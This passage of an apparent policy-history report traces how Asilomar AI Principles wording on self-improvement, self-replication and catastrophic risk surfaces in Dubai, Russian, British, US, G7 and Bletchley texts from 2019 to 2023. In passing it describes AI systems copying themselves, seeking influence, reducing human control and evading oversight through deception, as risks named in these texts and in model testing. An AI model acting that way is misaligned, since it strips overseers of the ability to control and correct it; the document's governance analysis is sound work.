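A nearby clause calls for "commensurate care", a phrase from principle 20, in designing systems that significantly affect people's lives.

Three matches so close together are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The bibliography lists the European Parliament's robotics resolution, the EU guidelines on trustworthy AI and a House of Lords report, but not the Asilomar principles. The drafters probably borrowed the wording without citing its source, either from the principles themselves or from another document that had copied them.

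The borrowing may go back to Dubai, because the federal drafters took the two security headings from the city and may well have taken the clauses beneath them too. In that case, whoever wrote the 2019 call to plan for increasingly intelligent AI had Asilomar's wording at hand. This makes a link probable but does not prove it for that line.

Smart Dubai's statements do not settle which sources it used. Its launch announcement (Smart Dubai, 2019) described a "benchmarking exercise" and consultations with city agencies and with companies including Microsoft, IBM and Google, but did not identify the documents used for comparison. A couple of months later, in *AI ethics and Dubai*, Collinge, writing as an adviser to the office, mentioned the EU's draft guidelines and work by the IEEE. The EU draft included a passage on self-improving AI, but it came out only weeks before Dubai's launch, which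 left little time to use it.

The idea could also have come from a speech by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In February 2018, eleven months before the toolkit, he told the World Government Summit in Dubai that superintelligence was coming and could extinguish the human race, and that governments could do little to control it at that point (Saudi Gazette, 2018). Officials in the city could therefore have heard about the subject from him. But Dubai's heading does not mention risk, let alone the extinction Bostrom warned about.

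### The part of the toolkit that Dubai used

Dubai put its toolkit into practice, but not the part about more intelligent AI. According to Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics*, the detailed guidelines expand on the "ethics" principle, which covers fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability. The questionnaire tests a system against those guidelines, so a developer could complete it without considering more intelligent AI.

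Song, who worked at the Dubai Digital Authority, Smart Dubai's successor, reports that the Roads and Transport Authority made the toolkit compulsory for all its AI systems. Its staff assessed 15 projects and found ethical shortcomings they had previously missed. Other uses included software that detects when emergency patients are deteriorating, a service for finding schools and a tool that scores the risk of customs declarations. Even this favourable account, by a city official describing the city's own programme, mentions no plan for increasingly intelligent AI, so the heading seems to have had no practical effect.

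Collinge had written that other policy instruments might suit the technology better than the toolkit within three years. The federal guidelines appeared a little under four years after the launch, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) still lists them among the country's instruments.

### Russia's clause and its heading

Clause 2.9 of Russia's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* is headed "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AISs" (AI systems). Asilomar principle 22 is titled "Recursive Self-Improvement", so a reader who saw only the clause's heading would expect the two to match.

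The first sentence of the code's clause encourages "AI Actors" to work together on identifying and verifying ways to create universal or "strong" AI, and on preventing the threats that AI systems may carry. The second places the use of strong AI "under the control of the state". Neither sentence mentions self-improvement. The term "AI Actors" covers developers, customers, data suppliers, operators and people who write regulations.

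The heading refers to self-improvement, but the text refers to "universal" or "strong" AI, which is roughly what this field now calls AGI. People might build AGI without any system improving itself. A program that writes computer viruses might also keep producing better versions of itself without being able to do anything else, and the sentence on state control would not cover that program, although the heading would.

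Principle 22 and the Russian clause also apply at different times. Suppose a laboratory lets a model design its successor, and each successor then does the same. Principle 22 addresses the danger that arises inside the laboratory while this cycle is running. The Russian code provides for state control over the *use* of strong AI, so the state might have no role until the laboratory has finished. Until then the clause only encourages cooperation, including on how to create strong AI.

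The mismatch has several possible explanations. The drafters may have assumed that strong AI would come about through self-improvement, and so treated the two as one subject. Someone may have rewritten the text and forgotten to change the heading. The translation may also have contributed, because the official English version is rough in places. For example, one section heading is "Humans are always responsibility". No known earlier draft shows which explanation is correct.

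State control could also conflict with Asilomar principle 23, under which superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". The two are compatible if control means supervision by a regulator, but not if it means that the Russian state decides what strong AI is for. The code does not specify which meaning applies, and it does not name a ministry, a licence or a test for when a system counts as strong.

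### Other parts of the Russian code

A less conspicuous clause of the Russian code, 2.1, is closer to Asilomar. Under it, the attention a company gives to ethics should be proportional to the risk, and the company should assess both the probability of a threat and its possible scale "in the short and long term". Probability and scale together determine expected impact, the measure in principle 21. But the code has no separate category for catastrophes, and the rule is standard in risk management, so it need not have come from Asilomar.

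The heading of clause 2.9 is therefore the only evidence for a link, and it is suggestive at most. "Recursive self-improvement" was a standard term by 2021. The code cites Russian laws, strategies and treaties but no foreign list of AI principles. The Asilomar attendees had few contacts among Russian researchers. The published list could have reached Moscow without them in four years, but there is no record that it did.

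### Who stood behind the code

The government helped develop the code but did not issue it as a regulation. HSE University, whose experts took part, reports that an alliance of organisations working on AI developed it with the government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko told the launch forum that President Vladimir Putin had asked the AI community in December 2020 to write an internal code of ethics, and that this code met the request. Chernyshenko also listed "precise wording" among the code's key principles, but clause 2.9 is not precisely worded.

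The first signatories included the technology company Yandex, the bank Sber, the state nuclear corporation Rosatom and several leading universities. Signing is voluntary. The alliance, not the government, runs the commission that considers applications and keeps the register of members. Members are supposed to appoint an ethics officer, but the code sets no penalty for breaking it. The code offers a mild incentive to sign, since membership "may be taken into account" in decisions about support for a company.

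The clause on self-improvement is also limited to civilian systems, as is the rest of the code, so it would not apply to strong AI that an army built for its own use. This is arguably where outside control would matter most.

Ruslan Ibragimov, a legal researcher at HSE University who helped write the code, expected its provisions to become part of technical standards and law. That would be the most likely way for clause 2.9 to have an effect, since it could have very little on its own. A company that signed the code and then built a self-improving system would have broken no rule, because the clause only encourages companies to cooperate. The state would first have needed a law or an agency to exercise the control the clause mentions.

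### The British sentence on AGI

The British government was the most explicit of the three. A section on risk and safety in its *National AI Strategy* (2021) opens by saying that the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the "unforeseeable changes" it would mean for the UK and the world. The sentence identifies both a kind of system, artificial general intelligence, and what could go wrong with it, misalignment, neither of which China's committee had identified in 2019.

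The government explained its reasoning in an earlier passage, "The longer term". It began with a reason for doubt, noting that since the 1950s AI's great promises had always been "about 20 years away". It acknowledged that AGI might seem like science fiction, but said that concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". It planned to focus first on existing systems, while monitoring the technology's development and steering it in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction". It also expected AI to disrupt society long before any system "wakes up".

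The British government took a middle position in the dispute that had divided the EU's expert group. It accepted that present problems came first, but did not conclude that officials should ignore future ones.

The two passages are short, and the strategy, which is more than 60 pages long, is mostly about skills, investment and growth. The foreword by the two responsible ministers, Kwasi Kwarteng and Nadine Dorries, does not mention AGI or catastrophic risk.

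### How the sentence got there

In the strategy, the government credits the AI Council, a group of advisers from industry, universities and the public sector, with a central role in gathering evidence. The council's *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021, made 16 recommendations, chief among them that the government should write a national strategy. The council and the Alan Turing Institute also surveyed the field. But the government did not attribute the strategy's passages on AGI to the council or anyone else.

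"The longer term" links to an article on the existential risk of AI that MIT Technology Review published in November 2016, two months before the Asilomar conference. Whoever wrote the passage knew the debate about existential risk and had at least one source older than the principles. The passage itself uses the term "extreme risks".

Britain also had research centres devoted to such risks. When the strategy came out, Toby Ord of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk issued a joint statement praising the government for recognising its responsibility to anticipate and manage unprecedented risks, and offering their help. They did not claim to have influenced the strategy's text.

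The British strategy's wording overlaps with the Asilomar principles in places. "Human-aligned" recalls principle 10, taking the possibility of AGI seriously is in the spirit of principle 19, and an action to "mitigate catastrophic risks" is close to principle 21. But the strategy does not cite the Asilomar list, and by 2021 these expressions were common among people who worked on AI safety. The wording could also have come through Demis Hassabis, who had signed the principles and ran the London company DeepMind. The strategy devotes a box to DeepMind's work on proteins, which shows that the government admired the company but is not evidence that DeepMind supplied the wording. The strategy may have borrowed from Asilomar, but the evidence is weaker than in the Emirates.

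### What the government promised

Unlike Dubai and the Russian alliance, the British government attached tasks to its words. Three of them concern long-term risk:

- The Office for AI, the unit in charge of AI policy, would coordinate work across government to assess "long term AI safety and risks". This included checking how much technical expertise the government had.
- The government would set up "horizon scanning", meaning a systematic watch for coming developments, to make itself more aware of AI safety.
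- It would work with national security and defence bodies and leading researchers on catastrophic risks.

The strategy's main text describes the third task as understanding how to "anticipate and prevent" catastrophic risks, while its summary describes it as understanding which public-sector actions can "safely advance AI and mitigate" them. Preventing a catastrophe is a more ambitious aim than mitigating one, and the summary adds the promotion of AI to the same task. In both versions, the government committed only to understanding the problem and placed no requirements on companies.

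Horizon scanning was due within six months, by about March 2022, but the work on catastrophic risks was listed under the "next 12 months and beyond", with no end date. The government could therefore have produced nothing on catastrophic risks by 2023 without missing a deadline. The list gives no budget for any of the three actions, and Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh urged the government to fund its commitments in the spending review due in autumn 2021.

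The government dealt with regulation separately. It planned a White Paper for early 2022 and set out three main options: removing existing rules, leaving AI to the regulators of each sector, or adding principles that apply across all sectors. It had favoured the second since 2018. It is not obvious where AGI would fit in that approach, or in the European Commission's 2020 White Paper. The strategy acknowledged that some issues might "fall between the gaps" between regulators but did not give AGI as an example.

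The White Paper came out in March 2023, about a year late and four months after the release of ChatGPT. The government also took much larger steps on AI safety that year, including hosting the summit at Bletchley Park. The 2021 sentence may have made those steps easier by showing that a minister could discuss AGI without embarrassment, but the order of events does not prove that it did.

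## Official warnings before the Bletchley summit, January to October 2023

In January 2023, two months before the British White Paper, a US agency advised organisations to stop developing an AI system where "catastrophic risks are present". By the end of October, the UN Secretary-General had spoken of existential risks, the President of the European Commission had quoted a warning about extinction, and the White House and the G7 had asked companies to test whether their models could copy themselves. The closest traceable sources for this wording are an open letter, definitions that AI companies used, and other official texts, and none of it came directly from the Asilomar AI Principles.

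### A stop clause in January

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. It released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, and its page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes the framework as voluntary. According to NIST, more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months. Most of that work came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and all of it before the open letters of spring 2023.

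In a passage on which risks to deal with first, *Framing Risk* (2023), an extract from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, states that if an AI system's risks are unacceptable, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them sufficiently. NIST gives three examples of unacceptable risk: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. NIST's guidance goes further than Asilomar principle 21, which requires planning and mitigation but not a halt.

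NIST did not define "catastrophic", and it left organisations to set a "reasonable risk tolerance" where no guidelines exist. For example, a company that discovers its new model gives partial help with making a dangerous pathogen would decide for itself whether the risk is catastrophic, and therefore whether NIST's advice to stop work applies.

NIST defined risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which is close to the "expected impact" of principle 21. The resemblance is explained by the sources NIST credited, an international standard on risk management and a US government circular from 2016, the year before the Asilomar conference.

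NIST's framework gave no source for its clause on catastrophic risks. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, may have influenced it. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) proposed standards for AI risks that could be catastrophic "at societal scale" while NIST was still drafting the framework. Dan Hendrycks also directed the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement on extinction in May 2023. The Berkeley group had an opportunity to influence NIST, but this evidence does not show that it supplied the clause. NIST has published the comments it received, which may show who asked for the clause.

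### Two open letters

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on AI labs to pause training of more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute's page now lists 31,810 signatures. The letter linked Asilomar directly to the 2023 debate by quoting principle 20, on a "profound change in the history of life on Earth". It did not quote principle 21, although it asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation.

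The second letter was a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety announced on 30 May in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including executives of the leading AI companies.

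Anyone who endorsed the first letter would have had to say how to stop companies from training models, but a politician could quote the second without committing to any measure. Within four months, both the British government and the President of the European Commission had used the second letter.

### The British government from March to June

In the White Paper, published a week after the pause letter, the UK Government proposed a central unit to monitor risks across the economy. These included improbable risks that would do great damage, and the government gave two examples: biosecurity risks from AI and "existential risks" from AGI. The letter is unlikely to be the source of this language, because it came out only a week earlier and the government had already written about AGI in 2021. The unit would identify, assess and prioritise risks, so the proposal placed no duty on any developer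 of AGI.

On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), reports that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". It does not explain what would cause an existential threat. The three company heads signed the extinction statement released six days later, so the British government was using this language with them before that statement was public.

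The next British text drew on the extinction statement. On 7 June the UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) said that "last week dozens of leading experts" had warned that AI might endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. The press office replaced "extinction" with the milder "endanger humanity".

### The Security Council in July

The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI on 18 July, chaired by the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly. According to the record of the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Secretary-General António Guterres told members that the creators of generative AI had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Principle 21 also pairs "catastrophic" with "existential", but the more obvious reference is the extinction statement, which many of those creators had signed seven weeks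 earlier. Guterres wanted a new UN body inspired by organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Zeng Yi, who had sat on the committee behind China's 2019 principles, spoke as an invited expert and gave his personal view. He said that near-term and long-term AI both "carry a risk of causing human extinction". He added that people had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades.

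China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke about controlling AI and did not mention extinction. He wanted to keep it from "running away from us like a wild horse", ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur", and preserve humankind's ability to pause it at critical moments.

Mozambique's language came closest to principle 22. Its deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, said AI models had become self-programming machines that automate their learning "through a continuous loop of self-improvement". This overstated what models could do in 2023. Mozambique also proposed a treaty if "credible evidence emerges" that AI poses an existential risk, whereas principle 21 calls for planning without requiring such evidence first.

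The British and American speeches were milder. Cleverly warned that AI could help states or others acquire weapons of mass destruction, but did not repeat the phrase "existential threats" from Sunak's joint statement. The US representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, listed misinformation, bias, malicious cyber operations and human rights abuses. Brazil's ambassador thought it premature to treat AI mainly as a security matter, because most of its effects would come from peaceful uses.

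### The White House commitments

That same week Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

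In the first commitment, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour before major public releases. They are to give "significant attention" to five subjects:

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- cyberattacks
- the use of tools, including control of physical systems
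- a model's ability to copy itself, or "self-replicate"
- harm to society, for instance through bias

The first two are mainly about misuse and the fourth could lead to loss of control. Extinction is not on the list.

The commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which the White House illustrated with GPT-4, Claude 2 and other released models. A company could therefore keep selling GPT-4 without testing whether it could copy itself. The companies also agreed to join a forum for developing or adopting safety standards, with NIST's framework as the first example, but they did not promise to follow that framework's advice to stop when catastrophic risks are present.

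### The State of the Union address in September

On 13 September European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen read the extinction statement to the European Parliament word for word, crediting it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" (von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address*). In 2017 the Parliament had deleted a sentence about human survival from its robotics resolution, and in 2019 the Commission's expert group had reduced its long-term concerns to a short passage.

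Von der Leyen asked the Parliament and member states to adopt the AI Act quickly, and suggested an international panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the one for climate science. She also announced that AI start-ups could train their models on Europe's public supercomputers. None of these proposals was specifically about extinction. The quotation gave a reason for urgency, but the proposals would have made just as much sense without it.

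### How "frontier AI" became an official term

Two research papers helped spread the idea that the most capable models needed rules of their own. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities, and research groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. They proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities, including "self-proliferation", roughly a model's ability to escape and keep itself running elsewhere.

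In July Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. Their affiliations included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

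The July paper cannot have introduced the term "frontier" to the British government, which was already using it in June. Sunak's joint statement of 24 May had used "the next technological frontier" as an ordinary metaphor, but the summit announcement two weeks later referred to "frontier systems" and called OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic the "three most advanced frontier AI labs". The expression was common in the industry by then.

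Companies and governments both adopted the term "frontier AI". On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and in September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) officially defined the term as general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed" the most advanced models of the day.

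The government acknowledged that its definition of frontier models built on those of "civil society and corporate actors", but did not name them. The closest is that of the Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies had defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities "currently present in the most advanced existing models" and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The government's definition also covered models that "match" those capabilities, so it included models already on the market.

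Neither definition mentions danger, which Anderljung and colleagues had used as their criterion. A harmless model therefore counts as frontier AI if it is capable enough, and a dangerous one stops counting once better models overtake it. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023 and is far behind it in 2026, but it can still give an attacker any help it could give then. The government partly allowed for this by including some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities in the summit's scope.

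The government also decided which dangers counted as frontier risks. The summit would focus on misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing national and international processes.

### The British papers of October

In the last week of October, the UK Government published three reports to prepare for the summit. The main one, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023), is a discussion paper covering societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The government stated on the paper's page that it "does not represent government policy".

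"Frontier AI", a UK government paper, reports that many experts fear people could lose control of advanced general-purpose systems and that the loss "could be permanent and catastrophic". Others doubt that anyone will ever build AI agents capable of it. According to the paper, the AI could cause a catastrophe only if it also controlled important systems, such as military or financial ones, which people might hand over or the AI might seize. The paper calls the risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed". A forum post, *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI"*, quotes the passage.

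An annex also addressed existential risk. Government Office for Science (2023) drew on work with more than 50 experts between April and September. The Journal's *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* (2023) quotes its conclusion that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier systems that were misaligned or badly controlled. Many experts thought this very unlikely. To pose such a threat, an AI would have to outpace countermeasures, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off.

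"Insufficient evidence to rule out" is a weak claim, since it holds for many unlikely events. It still puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk. The EU's expert group had done roughly the reverse in 2019, when it recorded that many members found such scenarios unrealistic. Asilomar principle 19 takes a position similar to the officials' on AI's future capabilities, but there is no sign that they had it in mind.

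The Journal also reported that the annex used British intelligence sources, probably confusing two of the three reports. The annex describes its method as expert engagement and desk research, while the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* mentions intelligence assessments only in connection with a separate report on generative AI up to 2025.

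### The Hiroshima texts and the Executive Order

On 30 October, two days before the summit, the G7's leaders welcomed two sets of guidance for companies (*Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders*, 2023). The guidance came from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 had begun that May under Japan's presidency.

The shorter text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, has 11 principles and rules out building or deploying systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security, and human rights". It mentions terrorism and criminal misuse, but not catastrophe, loss of control or self-replication.

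The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* expands on the same 11 points and identifies the risks to test for. These include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The list ends with the risk of an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city", an entire field of activity or an entire community.

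Much of the G7's list of risks comes from the White House commitments. The two passages on cyberattacks share 27 consecutive words, including the phrase "useful defensive applications". Neither text cites the other, but a match of that length cannot be chance, and the United States belongs to the G7. The G7 added nuclear risks, models training other models, and the risk of a chain reaction.

At the time, Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* read the clauses on self-replication and weapons as tacitly endorsing the view that AI may pose an existential risk. That reads too much into them, because a government can worry about a model that spreads like a computer worm without expecting it to end humanity, and the largest harm the G7 described was to a city.

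President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the same day. Unlike the other 2023 texts discussed here, it imposed legal duties on companies. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly as one that might help non-experts with weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The first two are forms of misuse, while the third is loss of control, which the definition treats as a property of a model that a company might already be training.

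Companies developing such models had to report their plans, security measures and safety test results to the government, including any tests of "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Until officials set another threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The order did not require a company to halt a model that failed a test.

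### Self-replication in 2017 and 2023

| Text | Wording | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principle 22, 2017 | Systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" | Apply "strict safety and control measures" |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Models' capacity to "make copies of themselves" | Give it "significant attention" in tests |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | "Self-replication or propagation" | Report test results to the government |
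| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Making copies "or training other models" | Devote attention to it "as appropriate" |

Principle 22 is stricter about what to do but covers fewer systems, only those designed to improve or copy themselves. Suppose a company builds a model to write software, and during a test the model copies itself to another server. Read literally, the principle does not apply, because nobody designed the model to do that. The three texts of 2023 do cover this case, because they concern what a model can do, whatever its makers intended.

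The White House commitments and the reporting clause in the Executive Order do not mention recursive self-improvement, the main subject of principle 22. The G7's phrase "training other models" would cover a model that trains its own successor, but also the routine practice of using a large model to train a smaller, cheaper one.

The most likely source of the 2023 wording is the companies' testing. Before releasing GPT-4 in March, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help. In preliminary tests it could not. In May, "Model evaluation for extreme risks" by Shevlane and colleagues included self-proliferation in its list of capabilities to test. OpenAI was among the companies that made the White House commitments in July. No drafting record confirms that the wording came from this testing, but the testing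 is a more direct source than the Asilomar principles and fits the wording better.

### What remains in force

| Text | Danger named | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Catastrophic risk of any kind | Voluntary, under revision |
| UK White Paper | Existential risk from AGI | A previous government's policy |
| White House commitments | Misuse, self-replication | Voluntary, with no fixed end date |
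| Speeches by Guterres and von der Leyen | Existential risk, extinction | Never binding |
| UK discussion paper and annex | Misuse, loss of control, existential threat | Never government policy |
| G7 code of conduct | Misuse, self-replication | Voluntary, still in use |
| Executive Order 14110 | Misuse, loss of control, self-replication | Revoked |

President Trump revoked the Executive Order on 20 January 2025, so the only binding text on the list lasted less than 15 months. In July 2025 his administration directed NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the NIST framework. The plan did not mention the clause on catastrophic risks, which remains in version 1.0 of the framework while NIST prepares a new version.

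The companies intended their White House commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, but did not say whose regulations. California's SB 53 covers some of the same issues, including safety frameworks, so a company could argue that part of its promise has lapsed. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* still lists the G7 code as a set of voluntary actions. In 2025 the OECD began collecting reports from companies on how they apply the code. The public can use these reports to compare companies' practices, but not to enforce the code.

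## The Bletchley Declaration, November 2023

On 1 November 2023, two days after the G7's code of conduct and President Biden's Executive Order, 28 countries and the European Union published the Bletchley Declaration, warning that the most advanced AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Most of the traceable wording came from the British government, which hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and none of it clearly came from the Asilomar AI Principles. A leaked draft shows that negotiators softened the warning in the two weeks before the summit and cut a clause about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. One of the remaining phrases entered EU law the following year, but by 2025 participants at later summits had dropped the warning.

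### Who signed and what they promised

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria among the countries represented. Russia is not on the list. New Zealand joined in October 2024. Inviting China was contentious, but the Carnegie Endowment later judged the decision "politically challenging but ultimately correct", arguing that potential catastrophic harms could not be addressed without China.

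Britain sent the other participants a draft dated 16 October and wanted to settle the wording by 25 October. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), which covers the leaked draft, also reports that the European Commission asked for a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety and for an approach in line with the EU's own AI legislation, including on advanced systems escaping control. Companies, academics and civil society groups joined governments for round tables on the summit's first day, according to *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK government, 2023). Those discussions can hardly have influenced the declaration, which came out the same day.

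The declaration is not legally binding. The governments "resolve" to cooperate on frontier risks, to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and to support an international research network. Their agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop safety policies in each country, which may differ according to "national circumstances". They also agreed to meet again in 2024. Britain had also proposed an annual report on the state of the science. The declaration doesn't mention it, but the project went ahead, and its experts published an interim version before ministers met again six months later.

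The Bletchley Declaration states that companies developing frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring its safety, including through testing. The governments "encourage" them to be open about their plans for measuring and mitigating harmful capabilities. If a company found that its new model could write effective cyberweapons, the declaration would make the company responsible for dealing with the problem but would not require it to tell anyone or delay the release.

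### What changed after 16 October

The extracts that Milligan and Deutsch published make it possible to compare much of the risk paragraph with the final version.

| Subject | Draft, 16 October | Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks" that "may arise" |
| Problem of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
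| Size of the harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Cause of the harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Capabilities of concern in narrow AI | "dangerous capabilities" | "capabilities that cause harm" |
| Opening principle | "For the common good, AI must be" safe | "for the good of all, AI should be" safe |

The biggest loss is the clause on influence, which described what researchers call power-seeking, in which an AI system gathers influence or resources because these help it reach its goals. The final wording covers more cases. If software that runs a power grid pursues a badly chosen target and its operators can't correct it in time, that is an issue of control even though the software isn't seeking influence or resources. But a minister reading the final text would learn less about how people might lose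 control of an AI system. The EU's expert group had made a similar cut in 2019, when it dropped its explanation of how self-improving AI might drift away from human values.

The word "dangerous" appears four times in the published extracts from the draft and its accompanying documents, but not in the declaration. "Dangerous capabilities" was the central idea of the two research papers that had helped spread the term "frontier AI" that summer, so the draft was closer to the papers' language than the final text.

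Some of the changes were neutral or made the text stronger. "Serious" is no weaker than the draft's "significant", and the final version kept "catastrophic". The draft said the risks arise partly because people do not fully understand what the models can do, and the final version adds that the capabilities are "therefore hard to predict".

No known record shows who asked for the cuts. The Commission probably did not object to the subject of control, since it wanted the agreed approach to cover that subject. Other governments may have found the clause on influence too speculative, or British officials may have rewritten it to make the declaration easier to sign.

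### Where the phrases came from

The table gives the nearest earlier text for each phrase. A link is labeled "documented" if a citation or drafting record supports it, "probable" if the wording and circumstances point to a common source, and "similar" if only the idea matches.

| Phrase in the declaration | Nearest earlier text | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Models that "match or exceed" today's most advanced ones | British definition for the summit | Documented |
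| | Frontier Model Forum's definition, July 2023 | Probable |
| "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" | British scope for the summit | Documented |
| "alignment with human intent" | British AI strategy, 2021 | Merely similar |
| Capabilities "not fully understood" | *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Merely similar |
| "cybersecurity and biotechnology" | British scope for the summit | Documented |
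| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Probable |
| "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | British AI strategy, 2021, and discussion paper, 2023 | Probable |

The UK government's discussion paper of 25 October, *Frontier AI*, defines frontier AI "for the purposes of the Summit" in almost the same words as the declaration. The government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) calls this "the government's chosen definition". That definition drew on companies' definitions and is closest to the Frontier Model Forum's.

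The declaration's definition of the frontier also includes some narrow AI, such as a program that might help design a toxin but can't write an essay. The reference to "today's" models is ambiguous. A middling model of 2026 is still at the frontier if "today" means November 2023, but not if it means the time of reading, since only the leading models at that time would then qualify.

The declaration pairs misuse with control because the British government had chosen these two subjects for the summit. The words about alignment are harder to trace, because they replaced the clause on influence late in the negotiations. Britain had written about "non-aligned" AGI in its 2021 strategy, but by 2023 the term "alignment" was so common that any delegation could have suggested it.

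In the Bletchley Declaration, governments acknowledged that people do not fully understand the capabilities of frontier AI. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues, had made a similar point, arguing that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. Asilomar principle 19 also advises against strong assumptions, but about the upper limits of future AI, whereas the Bletchley governments were unsure what existing models could already do.

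Cybersecurity and biotechnology were both in the October draft, Britain's plans for the summit and the White House commitments. The declaration adds that frontier AI may "amplify risks such as disinformation". Britain had meant to leave misinformation to other international bodies, so the addition suggests some participants wanted a broader list.

The declaration uses the word "catastrophic" but not "existential". The British government had promised work on "catastrophic risks" in 2021. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" in July 2023, and the British government's discussion paper of October 2023 reported fears that a loss of control could be "permanent and catastrophic".

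### Compared with the Asilomar principles

The declaration's language on alignment resembles Asilomar principle 10, but it refers to human intent rather than human values. A model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen follows its user's intent but violates almost everyone's values, a case the declaration covers under misuse. The principle also calls on designers to build systems whose goals reliably align with human values, while the declaration's risk paragraph only identifies alignment as a possible source of problems.

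The declaration includes "appropriate human oversight" in a long list of matters that governments need to address, but it doesn't discuss whether to delegate decisions to AI, the subject of Asilomar principle 16. This fits the general move from delegation to supervision in official texts since 2017.

The declaration shares the word "catastrophic" with principle 21 but omits its rule that planning for and mitigation of risks be "commensurate with their expected impact". It uses the related word "proportionate" for a different purpose, recommending that governments consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which can be a reason to regulate lightly.

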